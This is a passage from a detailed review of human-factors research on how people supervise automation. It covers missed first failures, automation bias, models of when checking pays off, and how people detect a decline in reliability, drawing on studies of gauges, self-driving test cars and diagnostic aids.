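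Having other tasks therefore lowered detection of the automation failure by 30 percentage points, but it also lowered manual detection by 17. The 88% detection rate without other tasks is a little below the near-perfect rate in the single-task experiment of 1993, where failures were much more common. Perhaps people detect fewer failures when failures are rare, even with nothing else to do, but the difference amounts to a handful of missed failures.

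A difference in duration weakens the comparison with manual monitoring. The manual figures come from a 5-minute practice block, when people were fresh, and the automation figures come from half an hour of watching. People watching four gauges by hand for 30 minutes might also have missed a single malfunction. Molloy and Parasuraman also found that people caught early failures more often than late ones. That could mean that a longer run of correct operation made people less watchful, or just that they were getting tired. Both explanations fit because, in a session with no earlier failures, people get more tired as the run gets longer.

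The term "single failure" also seems to need qualifying, because the 88% figure probably pools two or more sessions per person. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 12 members, and no whole number of people out of 12 comes to 88%. With pooled sessions, some of the failures would have been the second or third that a participant had met.

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) reported a larger test in which 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. The margin of error on the 34% figure is about 11 percentage points either way, so it is safe to conclude that most people in this situation would overlook the miss.

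People overlooked the miss twice as often as the false alarm. The difference was similar in the 2019 experiment with three displays. Trust in the automation rose among people who did not detect the failures and fell among those who did.

Foroughi and colleagues also tracked eye movements. People who detected the failures looked at the centre feed for longer and switched to it more often. Those who caught the false alarm scanned in a more complex pattern during the two minutes centred on it, but half of that period came after the false alarm began. The complex scanning may therefore have resulted from noticing something odd rather than helped people notice it. All 73 people worked with the automation, so the study did not measure how many would have found the same target by searching the feeds themselves.

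### Controllers and drivers

Experienced professionals seem to be affected too. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation where pilots had more freedom to choose their own routes. A computer aid pointed out pairs of aircraft heading for a conflict. While the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lighter workload. When it failed on one conflict, they were worse at detecting that conflict than controllers working without an aid. Thackray and Touchstone's students had shown no such deficit, but they had no other work to do.

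In *Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation in the Automated Highway System*, De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) put drivers in a simulator that steered and controlled speed for them in a closely spaced line of cars. When the system failed to deal with an emergency, only about half of the drivers took back control effectively.

Drivers in a simulator can assume they won't be hurt. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) instead used a real car on a test track. Their 106 drivers were Volvo employees who did not work on developing automation. The car drove itself behind another car for 30 minutes, at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react.

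The car braked by itself for the first 30 drivers, who received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. Victor and colleagues gave them fuller instructions, and the car reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too much. In the final experiment, 60 drivers also had half an hour of training on the car's limits, including a video of it failing to detect an obstacle. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still crashed. Reminders to keep hands on the wheel did not help either. In the final experiment, nine of the 30 drivers who received them crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not.

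Victor and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe these drivers as crashing with their eyes on the obstacle. In the final experiment, 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with only 3 of the 44 who avoided the obstacle, so looking at the road evidently still helped. By a stricter count, about 15 of the 76 drivers (20%) watched the road throughout the last five seconds and still crashed.

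Most of the drivers who crashed in the final experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Others had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. The drivers had seen the obstacle but misjudged whose job it was to avoid it, which is a different problem from missing a gauge.

The test track may have exaggerated the problem. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, with two test leaders on board, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had deliberately done nothing. The study also had no comparison group driving by hand, and a few drivers in such a group might have hit the obstacle too.

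### Whether people miss the first failure more than the second

People often miss a single rare failure. The phrase "first-failure effect" sometimes refers to this, and sometimes to the separate claim that people miss the first failure more often than later ones. Supporting the second claim requires comparing a first failure with a later one, because people might miss every rare failure at the same rate.

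Merlo, Wickens and Yeh (2000), in *Effect of Reliability on Cue Effectiveness and Display Signaling*, studied displays that direct a person's attention towards a target. Performance suffered more from the cue's first error than from later errors. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, with an aid that helped people decide how to engage enemy targets. However, Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000), in *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, did not find the effect consistently when pilots used a display that predicted the paths of other aircraft.

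If a study compares how the same person responds to earlier and later automation failures, the person has also had more practice at the task by the second failure. A cleaner method is to put the test failure at the same point for everyone and vary whether people have already experienced a failure.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students supervise the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. Whenever something broke, a red alarm came on and a computer aid offered a diagnosis. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting it. At the same time, they had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a communications signal. They had spent about four hours learning the system and had passed a test on finding faults without the aid. The experimenters told them that the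 aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses.

At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. It had given either 5 or 20 correct ones in a row just beforehand, and for half the students it had also been wrong once at the very start. The table shows how many students in each group of 22 accepted the final wrong diagnosis:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
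|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 | 3 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 | 2 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students facing their first failure were about four times as likely to go along with it. This is good evidence for a first-failure effect in the strict sense, but only 11 people made the mistake, and an exact test for small samples gives a *p*-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

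One early failure also made people check more thoroughly. Students who had experienced a failure looked at 97.4% of the information they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not, and the gap did not appear to narrow over two hours. But their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses.

The students could learn this lesson from the early failure because they found out about it. If a student accepted a wrong diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red. By contrast, people who overlooked the failures on Foroughi and colleagues' search feeds came away trusting the automation more, and as far as they knew, the next failure would be the first.

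Noticing one failure may not prepare people for a different one. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. When a rubbish bag appeared 15 minutes later, 5 of the 16 crashed. The two events are too different to compare fairly, but the drivers did not do dramatically better the second time.

Reichenbach and colleagues' results give less support to the idea that a longer run without errors makes people more vulnerable. Among students with no earlier failure, fewer were fooled after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, although the difference was not significant. Molloy and Parasuraman had found that late failures were harder to catch than early ones. The alarm in the spacecraft task may explain the disagreement. A red light showed students when they needed to think, so they did not have to stay alert for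 two hours, whereas people watching the gauges had to keep looking without a prompt. If so, the length of the run mattered in the gauge task mainly because watching for a long time is hard. This is speculative, since the tasks differed in many other ways.

### What people expect, and how the automation fails

In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) led some participants in simulated air traffic control to expect highly reliable automation and others to expect less reliable automation. Everyone's automation worked perfectly until its one failure. Those who expected lower reliability were better at detecting the failure, so people's beliefs about reliability can affect detection even when actual reliability is the same.

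The warnings in Victor and colleagues' final experiment were much more detailed, but 16 of the 60 drivers still crashed. Perhaps half an hour of smooth driving outweighed training that most of the drivers had attended days earlier. However, every driver in that experiment had the training, and more might have crashed without it. Drivers who expect a machine to make mistakes in general may also fail to recognise, within three seconds, that it is making one now.

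The way an aid fails also affects how well people perform. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let people get used to an aid that correctly diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. A control group worked without an aid throughout. People whose aid disappeared took longer to find the fault and were somewhat less accurate, but those given a wrong diagnosis lost far more accuracy.

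An operator whose aid stops working knows that they must diagnose the fault themselves. A wrong diagnosis looks just like a correct one, so the operator may accept it instead of searching for the cause. Researchers call this tendency "automation bias". The result need not conflict with Foroughi and colleagues' finding that false alarms are easier to catch than misses. Someone already working on a fault will readily notice that the diagnosis is missing, but may have no sign that the automation has overlooked a target.

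Making people check the evidence would have helped some of the 11 students who accepted the last wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, because six of them had not looked at everything they needed. The other five had opened every relevant reading. When the experimenters stopped the program and asked what those readings had been, four of the five could not recall them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. The fifth knew that the evidence contradicted the diagnosis but could not clearly explain why he had accepted it anyway. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall the readings correctly.

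Reichenbach and colleagues called this "looking-but-not-seeing". In earlier experiments, Dietrich Manzey's group found that up to half of the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary information. The students may instead have taken in the readings, and then remembered them in a way that fitted the decision they had just made. The experimenters asked them only after the decision, so the data can't rule this out.

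In either case, "complacency" is a poor description of what these five did, because they monitored as much as the task required. In eye-tracking data or a log of mouse clicks, they would have looked like careful supervisors, and so would many of the drivers who crashed. Neither record shows whether a person has understood what is on the screen.

### The 2024 dispute over laboratory failures

Experimenters usually make automation fail in simple ways, by having it miss something, give a wrong answer or switch off. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that researchers had never properly defined automation failure, and so had no clear way to decide which failures fairly test human performance. They reviewed three aviation safety events that a narrow definition leaves out, and proposed a classification of failures with three main types.

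An elementary failure is a simple breakdown, such as a loss of power or an error in the control logic. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as its designers intended but in conditions they did not design it for, or it may compensate for a broken component so well that nobody notices the fault. The third type is a breakdown in the interaction between person and machine, for example when the automation enters a mode that the operator doesn't know about.

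Part of the background was a dispute over the "lumberjack" analogy, which says that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. For automation, this means that the more of a job a machine takes over, the better routine performance is and the worse people cope when the machine fails. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues reported this pattern in a meta-analysis of 18 studies. The analogy concerns how much the machine does, which is separate from how reliable it is, since a machine could take over a whole job and do it badly.

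Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack model's prediction in 2020 with professional nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale control room simulator. The operators dealt with a relief valve stuck open while working with four degrees of automation. More automation had no significant effect on their response times or task performance. The operators also had better awareness of the situation with more automation, although the model predicts worse awareness.

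Wickens and colleagues replied that the study may have been too small to detect the effect and had measured awareness inappropriately. They also noted that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the model. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, later made similar criticisms. Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the concern about the study's size by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and again found no significant effect on response times or task performance. This does not prove that the lumberjack effect is absent in control rooms, but it makes it risky to assume that a pattern found mostly in simpler laboratory tasks will appear there.

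Fifteen commentaries accompanied or followed the 2024 article, and many supported the call for more realistic failures. Shayne Loft, who worked on the 2023 experiment with instructed expectations, included his own work in the criticism. He wrote that participants typically receive a fixed quota of failures at random moments, so they can learn only how often the automation fails. The operators he had observed in aviation and defence knew more about when their equipment was likely to perform poorly. Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 automation failures from studies of automated driving and found that only two of the studies used systemic failures. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, none of the commentators defended the usual laboratory failures as representative.

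Researchers agreed less about how broadly to define automation failure. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to include failures in whole systems of people and machines. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification and argued that operators see any loss of the machine's help as a failure, whatever its technical cause. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, questioned how useful the concept remains as the system is defined more broadly. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted several additions to their list but resisted broadening the definition much further, because one that covers every bad outcome would give experimenters nothing specific to test.

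If the criticism is right, experiments on first failures could either underestimate or overestimate how well operators detect real ones. Operators who know that their equipment struggles in heavy rain can watch it more closely when it rains. They can't use such knowledge when a failure comes at a random moment, so laboratory results may underestimate experienced operators. On the other hand, a pointer that drifts out of range is at least visible. If real automation hides a fault by compensating for it, the share of operators who notice may be lower than the 58% who caught the single failure in Molloy and Parasuraman's multi-task condition.

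The rubbish bag in Victor and colleagues' study is closer to a systemic failure than most laboratory events are, because the car was working properly but was not built to avoid the bag. In the final experiment, the drivers had learned about this kind of limit in advance. Most of them steered or braked in time, which is better than the gauge experiments might suggest, but about one in four did not.

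## Why steady, reliable automation is watched less

The usual explanation is that a long run of correct outputs leads people to expect few failures, so they check the automation less often and miss failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere. Experiments support some parts of this explanation better than others. Checking less often may also be quite sensible.

### What a clean record justifies expecting

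Suppose someone has no idea how often a machine fails, so that every error rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely to her. She then sees *n* correct outputs and no errors. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, her estimate of the error rate should now be

1/(*n* + 2).

An operator might start out as if she had already seen one correct output and one error. After 20 correct outputs in a row, she should put the error rate at about 4.5%, and after 100 at about 1%.

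Her estimate is still quite uncertain. A machine with error rate *e* gets *n* outputs right in a row with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. So 3/*n* is a rough 95% upper bound on the error rate, and after 20 correct outputs she can't rule out an error rate of nearly 15%.

Most people have heard something about a machine before they use it. We could treat hearing that it is 95% reliable as equivalent to having seen 19 correct outputs and one error. After another 100 correct outputs, the person's estimate of the error rate would be 1/120, or 0.8%. Someone who hears that the same machine is 60% reliable would start with 12 correct outputs and 8 errors, and after the same 100 correct outputs would estimate 8/120, or 6.7%. The starting total of 20 is arbitrary, but the example shows how the instructions in Bowden and colleagues' air traffic experiment could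 still affect people after a long run without errors.

These formulas assume a fixed error rate and independent outputs. A machine that fails only in fog could work perfectly through a thousand clear days, and its supervisor would learn nothing about how it performs in fog.

People also tend to count the failures they overlook as successes. If the error rate is *e* and a person notices a share *d* of the errors, the error rate she sees is *e* × *d*. For example, the detection rate for the automation miss on the near-perfect search feeds was 34%. At that detection rate, a person using a machine that is 95% reliable sees errors in 1.7% of outputs, so the machine looks 98.3% reliable to her. This would explain why Foroughi and colleagues found that trust rose among people who had overlooked the failures.

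Overlooked failures may also have made the poorer software in the 1993 gauge experiment look better than it was. At 56.25% reliability, it left 7 of every 16 malfunctions uncorrected. If people caught a third of those, they noticed the software fail on about 15% of malfunctions, close to the better software's true failure rate of 12.5%. But people with the better software would have noticed fewer failures too, about 4%, so this can't fully explain why the two constant-reliability groups did about equally badly.

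### When checking stops paying

Checking an output is worthwhile when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*,

where *c* is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error and *k* is the cost of the check. Suppose that an uncaught error costs 1,000, a check costs 2 and a check catches 80% of errors. Checking then pays only if the error rate is above 2/(0.8 × 1,000), which is 0.25%, or one in 400.

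A person who started with no information and has seen no errors reaches that point after 398 correct outputs, and from then on expects a check to cost more than it saves. A more cautious person, who uses the upper bound of 3/*n*, would keep checking until 1,200 correct outputs. Neither is careless, as long as the assumed costs are right and they have actually examined the outputs they count as correct.

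The second condition matters a lot. Suppose the true error rate is 0.5%. Each check is worth 0.005 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 4, twice its cost, so she should check everything. If she checks only 42.5% of outputs, she notices 34% of the errors and sees an error rate of 0.17%. She calculates that a check is worth only 1.36, less than its cost, and stops checking. After that she sees no errors, so her experience gives her no reason to start again. She could have avoided this by calculating the error rate from only the outputs she had checked. She would have found errors in 0.4% of them, still enough to justify checking.

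In the multi-task condition, the main drawback of looking at the gauges is neglecting the other tasks. When the gauges are a person's only task, looking at them has almost no drawback, so it is worth doing even if failures are very rare. This fits the 1993 experiment, in which people with a single task detected nearly all failures. A student who overlooks a displaced pointer in the laboratory also has much less to lose than an airline pilot at work, and so has less reason to check.

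### How much watching is enough

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used similar reasoning to question the evidence for complacency. They argued that low monitoring counts as complacency only if it is below the optimal rate, because a person with several displays can't look at them all at once and will miss some events even if she divides her attention perfectly.

In the 1960s John Senders used information theory to set an optimal rate of looking. He proposed that to follow a moving pointer, a person has to look at it at least twice per cycle of its fastest movement. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 cycles per second would need about 0.96 looks per second. When five high school students watched six dials, they looked more often at the faster ones, but the differences were smaller than the theory required. According to the line Senders fitted to their data, they looked at the fastest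 dial about half as often as the theory required and at the slowest more than three times as often.

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and modern eye-tracking equipment and got similar results. They also found that people looked at irregular intervals, and that whether they looked at a dial depended on its pointer's current angle and speed. People came closer to the theoretical rates when the fastest dials were in the middle of the display, where looking at them took less effort. An optimal rate based only on how fast an instrument moves therefore omits much of what determines when people look at it.

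Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard for the gauge task in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. They concluded that the best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation had the less efficient monitoring strategy, but it became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency.

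Their conclusion about reliability seems to conflict with the cost-of-checking formula, in which a lower error rate makes checking less worthwhile, but which one applies depends on the person's goal. To be certain of catching every failure in the 1993 task, a participant had to look at each gauge at least once every 10 seconds, because a displaced pointer reset itself after that. This was true whether a block had two failures or seven. If she could accept missing some failures in exchange for better tracking, the best rate of looking did depend on how often failures occurred.

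The improvement over time is also weaker evidence against complacency than Bagheri and Jamieson suggest. Someone who watches too little from the start and slowly improves could still be complacent under the working definition.

Another way to answer Moray and Inagaki is to use a task with an explicit standard. The students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study had to verify every diagnosis from a fixed set of readings, and on average they monitored less than this standard required. The standard itself may not have been optimal, since opening every reading takes time away from other tasks. Moray and Inagaki's objection still seems right for most of the gauge experiments, which had neither a calculated optimum nor an explicit rule about how often to look. Designers still have to deal with the missed failures, whether or not the operator divided her attention well.

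### Why steadiness might matter

Expecting few errors could explain why people watch highly reliable automation less. It does not so easily explain why the variable schedules in 1993 produced much better monitoring than the constant ones, since both had the same average reliability.

Parasuraman and colleagues explained the reduced monitoring as premature cognitive commitment, Langer's idea that people keep relying on a first impression they had no reason to question when they formed it. Someone whose software behaves the same way in every block never gets a reason to reconsider that impression, but if the software's reliability keeps changing, any single impression soon becomes wrong.

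However, the 1993 results imply that such a commitment either takes more than 10 minutes to form or weakens after a low-reliability block. Half of the variable group started with a block at 87.5% reliability, so their first 10 minutes were the same as the constant-high group's. The variable group caught 82% of failures overall. Even if those who started with the low-reliability block had caught every failure, those who started with the high-reliability block would still have caught about 64%, roughly twice the constant group's average of 33%.

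It is also unclear why a fixed impression would always make people watch less. Someone who decides early that the software misses nearly half of all malfunctions has good reason to watch it closely.

A simpler explanation is that periods of frequent failure keep people from expecting that nothing will go wrong. Suppose a person has a one-in-three chance of catching each failure, independent of the others. She has about a 44% chance of missing every failure in a block with two, but only a 6% chance in a block with seven. Even an inattentive person will therefore almost certainly notice a failure in a poor block, which may prompt her to look more often and catch more of the later ones. Under either explanation, constant low reliability should also keep people watchful, as it did in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment but not in the 1993 experiment.

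In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) built a computer model of the operator using a connectionist network, in which experience strengthens or weakens the connections between simple units. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and periodically handing control back to the operator.

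A network of this kind can learn not to check a gauge because not checking it has usually been followed by a good outcome. Complacency could then arise from ordinary learning, without any deliberate judgement about whether a check is worth the effort. This would also explain why handing back control helps, since the operator practises responding again.

Reproducing known results only modestly supports a model, because quite different models might reproduce them too. The constant-low schedule would be a better test. Farrell and Lewandowsky published their model four years before Bagheri and Jamieson reported that people monitored well on this schedule, so its prediction could show which of the two conflicting experiments the model fits.

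### What people look at and what they notice

There is fairly good evidence that people miss failures because they look less. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, air traffic controllers who missed the conflict had made fewer fixations (brief pauses of the eyes on one spot) on the radar display. In Bagheri and Jamieson's study, however, differences in the gaps between looks accounted for only about a third of the variation in detection.

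People can also miss a failure that is right in front of them. In 1997, Duley and colleagues placed the gauges over the tracking display, in the center of people's vision as they steered, and people still missed failures. Since they were already looking in the right place, they must have failed to take in the pointer's position or to act on it. People may also want more evidence before responding when failures are rare. Moving a display to where the operator is already looking may therefore not be enough to prevent missed failures.

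There is less evidence that people look away because they expect few failures. Researchers usually measure this expectation by asking people how much they trust the automation. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* and found that people who trusted the automation's performance more looked less at the task it was monitoring. They found no such relationship for trust based on understanding how the automation works or on what its designers intended. This fits the usual explanation, because expecting few failures is a belief about performance, but it doesn't establish whether the trust or the reduced looking comes first.

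Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people track a target while a warning system with 70% reliability helped them monitor a second task. Over three sessions, people's trust in the system's performance rose and they looked less at the second task. The researchers suggest that repeated experience can help people match their trust to the system's true ability. That may be too optimistic, because people who look less will probably notice fewer of the system's errors, which could raise their trust.

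Trust may also matter less for silent failures than for false alarms. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated drone collision task, and Yamani's *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* appears to report the same experiment. The aid was either perfect or 70% reliable, and in some conditions it made more false alarms than misses, or the reverse. Trust grew during the experiment only when the aid was perfect, unlike in the three-session study.

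Errors made people less willing to follow the aid's alerts, and lower trust statistically accounted for some of that effect. Errors also affected whether people accepted the aid's silence as a sign that all was well, but trust did not account for that effect. In the gauge task, the automation always fails by giving no alert, so trust ratings may be least informative about the kind of failure that complacency researchers have studied most. This could help explain why trust accounted for only about 15% of the variation in detection in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment.

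In an experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, people looked about equally at three displays of different reliability. This also doesn't fit the simple idea that people monitor each machine as closely as its error rate warrants.

Attention can also drift for reasons that have little to do with reliability. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) asked 16 employees of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA to supervise an autopilot as it steered an unmanned aircraft around obstacles. Each participant did two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong way around 5 of 67 groups of obstacles (7%) in one session and 27 of 67 (40%) in the other. About every two minutes, participants answered a questionnaire about what they had just been thinking and how much they trusted the system.

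Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 with the more reliable autopilot and 2.93 with the less reliable one, so people noticed the difference. But neither the autopilot's reliability nor people's trust in it had a significant effect on how often they thought about something unrelated to the task. Such thoughts rose from 30% of reports in the first 10 minutes to 47% in the last 10.

When people's minds wandered, their pupils were smaller and they blinked more often, which Gouraud and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were taking in less from the screen. How often their eyes moved and how long they fixated did not change significantly, so a person could seem to be scanning a display normally while thinking about something else.

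Participants also caught most of the autopilot's errors in both sessions, about 92% with the more reliable autopilot and 87% with the less reliable one. The published text reverses these rates, but the 87% corresponds to an average of 23.41 errors caught, which is possible only in the less reliable session, where there were 27 errors. An orange circle warned participants when the aircraft was too close to an obstacle, so these failures were much easier to spot than a displaced pointer.

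The study had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect of reliability on mind wandering. The task may also have limited any complacency, because participants had to click a button to acknowledge each manoeuvre and had no other work competing for their attention. Gouraud and colleagues note that operators with thousands of hours of experience might behave differently. They also could not test whether mind wandering caused people to miss the autopilot's errors, because none of the questionnaires that came just after a participant's action coincided with a missed collision.

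## How people notice that reliability has changed

A machine's reliability can change over time. Dust settles on the bottling plant's camera lens, a supplier updates the software, or the plant switches to thicker glass that reflects light differently. Such changes may not trigger an alarm, so the supervisor has to infer them from the machine's errors. She has to notice some of those errors, remember how often they used to happen and judge whether the recent ones are more than bad luck.

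One gross error lets her skip most of this work. If the camera system passes a bottle with no neck, she knows at once that something is wrong, because a working system would almost never do that. But when reliability slips from 99% to 97%, each extra error looks like the errors the system has always made. She can detect the change only from how often errors occur, and she doesn't know when it began. Suppose the system handles 1,000 cracked bottles at 99% reliability and the next 200 at 97%. She should expect 10 errors and then 6, so reliability over the whole run is still 98.7%.

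A person monitoring an automated system can also miss a drop in its reliability if she becomes less attentive, because she judges reliability by the errors she notices. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3% while the share of errors she notices falls from 60% to 20%, she notices errors in 0.6% of cases both before and after.

### How many cases it takes to tell 99% from 97%

Imagine an ideal observer who checks every case perfectly and knows that reliability is either 99% or 97% throughout. In 100 cases, she expects one error at 99% and three at 97%. These are hard to tell apart because a 97% reliable machine has about a one-in-five chance of making at most one error.

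She needs about 530 cases to tell 99% reliability from 97% with less than a 5% risk of being wrong, whichever figure is true. She can expect about 5 errors if reliability is 99% and about 16 if it is 97%, and should conclude that it is 97% if she counts 10 or more. Her actual risk of being wrong is then about 4% in either case.

She can often finish sooner by weighing the evidence after each case. An error is three times as likely at 97% reliability as at 99%, while a correct output is very slightly less likely. After *n* cases with *k* errors, the logarithm of the odds in favour of 97%, starting from even odds, is

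*k* × 1.099 − (*n* − *k*) × 0.0204.

When a person is judging whether a system is 97% or 99% reliable, it takes about 54 correct outputs to offset the evidence from one error. If she stops once she is 95% sure either way, she needs roughly 200 cases on average when reliability is 97% and 290 when it is 99%.

Real supervisors take longer. Someone who spot-checks one output in ten needs 5,300 outputs to make 530 checks. By then, the machine will have made 159 errors at 97% reliability, compared with 53 at 99%.

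### Declines that nobody announces

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how large a drop in reliability people need before they report one. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios, which began with at least 60 training trials showing the aid's normal reliability, either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked the aid's individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first thought its reliability had fallen for good.

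The researchers noted whether each person had pressed the button by trial 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which turned 720 scenarios into 3,600 yes-or-no results. They then fitted a psychometric function, a curve that relates the size of a change to the probability that people report it:

*P*(report) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *β* × loss)).

Here the loss is the drop in percentage points, and *α* and *β* depend on the starting reliability and the number of trials. The model also allowed some people to press the button more readily than others. The curve reaches 50% when the loss equals −*α*/*β*, which Tan and colleagues took as the detection threshold. For a 90% reliable aid after 100 trials, *α* is −2.359 and *β* is 0.514, so the threshold is 4.6 points. The table gives the thresholds in percentage points:

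| Trials watched | Aid starting at 75% | Aid starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The thresholds for 20 trials are extrapolations, because no one experienced a drop of more than 10 points. The difference between the two starting levels was statistically significant only at 80 and 100 trials.

Tan and colleagues suggest that high initial reliability makes people more reluctant to report a failure. Their fitted curves support this, but they also show that the lower threshold for the 75% aid leads to more false reports. If reliability never dropped, a typical participant would still press the button by trial 100 in about 31% of scenarios with the 75% aid, compared with 9% with the 90% aid.

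People were better at distinguishing a 5-point drop from no drop when the aid started at 90% than when it started at 75%. The fitted probabilities convert to a d′ of about 1.5 for the 90% aid and 1.0 for the 75% aid. A 5-point drop from 90% raises the number of errors by half, while the same drop from 75% raises it by a fifth. If errors occurred at random, an ideal observer counting them over 100 trials would have a d′ of about 1.5 and 1.1, respectively. The participants therefore seem to have used the evidence nearly as well as they could.

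However, the conditions were unusually favourable, because participants knew that reliability might fall, had just seen the aid's normal performance and had no competing task. Participants also varied a lot in how readily they reported a change. According to the model, someone one standard deviation more reluctant to report than the typical participant would have needed a drop of more than 8 points from either starting level, even after 100 trials.

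People are worse at noticing changes in reliability when they can decide for themselves how much evidence to collect. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins with 25%, 50% or 75% accuracy. Once a student felt they understood the robot's initial accuracy, it either changed or stayed the same. The student then watched until confident of the robot's current accuracy and reported a rise, a fall or no change.

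Students were right 36% of the time when reliability had not changed, 48% after it changed by 25 percentage points and 67% after it changed by 50 points. Guessing would have given 33%. The median student decided after seeing 5 to 7 objects, depending on the condition, but it takes about 40 to tell 50% reliability from 75% with a 5% risk of error. Students who watched for longer tended to be more accurate.

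Furuya and colleagues also compared the students with a simple rule of reporting a rise in accuracy after at least 4 successes in 6. When the robot's accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, the rule would have been right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the students. But this comparison overstates the rule's advantage, because the rule would also have reported a rise 34% of the time if accuracy had stayed at 50%.

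### Learning when every answer is known

Feedback removes one obstacle to noticing a change in reliability, because people no longer have to catch the errors themselves. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) analysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated adviser. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) had already reported some of the data. After every decision, the students learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the adviser's next classification would be correct. In most conditions, the adviser's reliability changed without warning.

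The students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it, and the latest outcome had a large influence. Strickland and colleagues compared eight models of how people might form these estimates. The best overall used a "delta rule", in which each outcome moves the estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate).

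The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the best model, a person keeps a fast and a slow estimate, and reports the slow one unless the two are far apart. In one condition, *α* averaged 0.35 for the fast estimate and 0.03 for the slow one, and people switched to the fast estimate when the two differed by more than 0.30.

Suppose both estimates start at 90%. After one error, the fast estimate falls to 58.5% and the slow one to 87.3%, a gap just too small to make the person switch to the fast estimate. A second error in a row lowers them to 38% and 85%, and the person switches and reports 38%. A single correct answer then narrows the gap enough that the person returns to the slow estimate of 85%. Under this model, a cluster of errors alarms people, but a few extra errors spread over a long period do not. After a lasting change, the slow estimate takes about 23 cases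 to move halfway to the new level.

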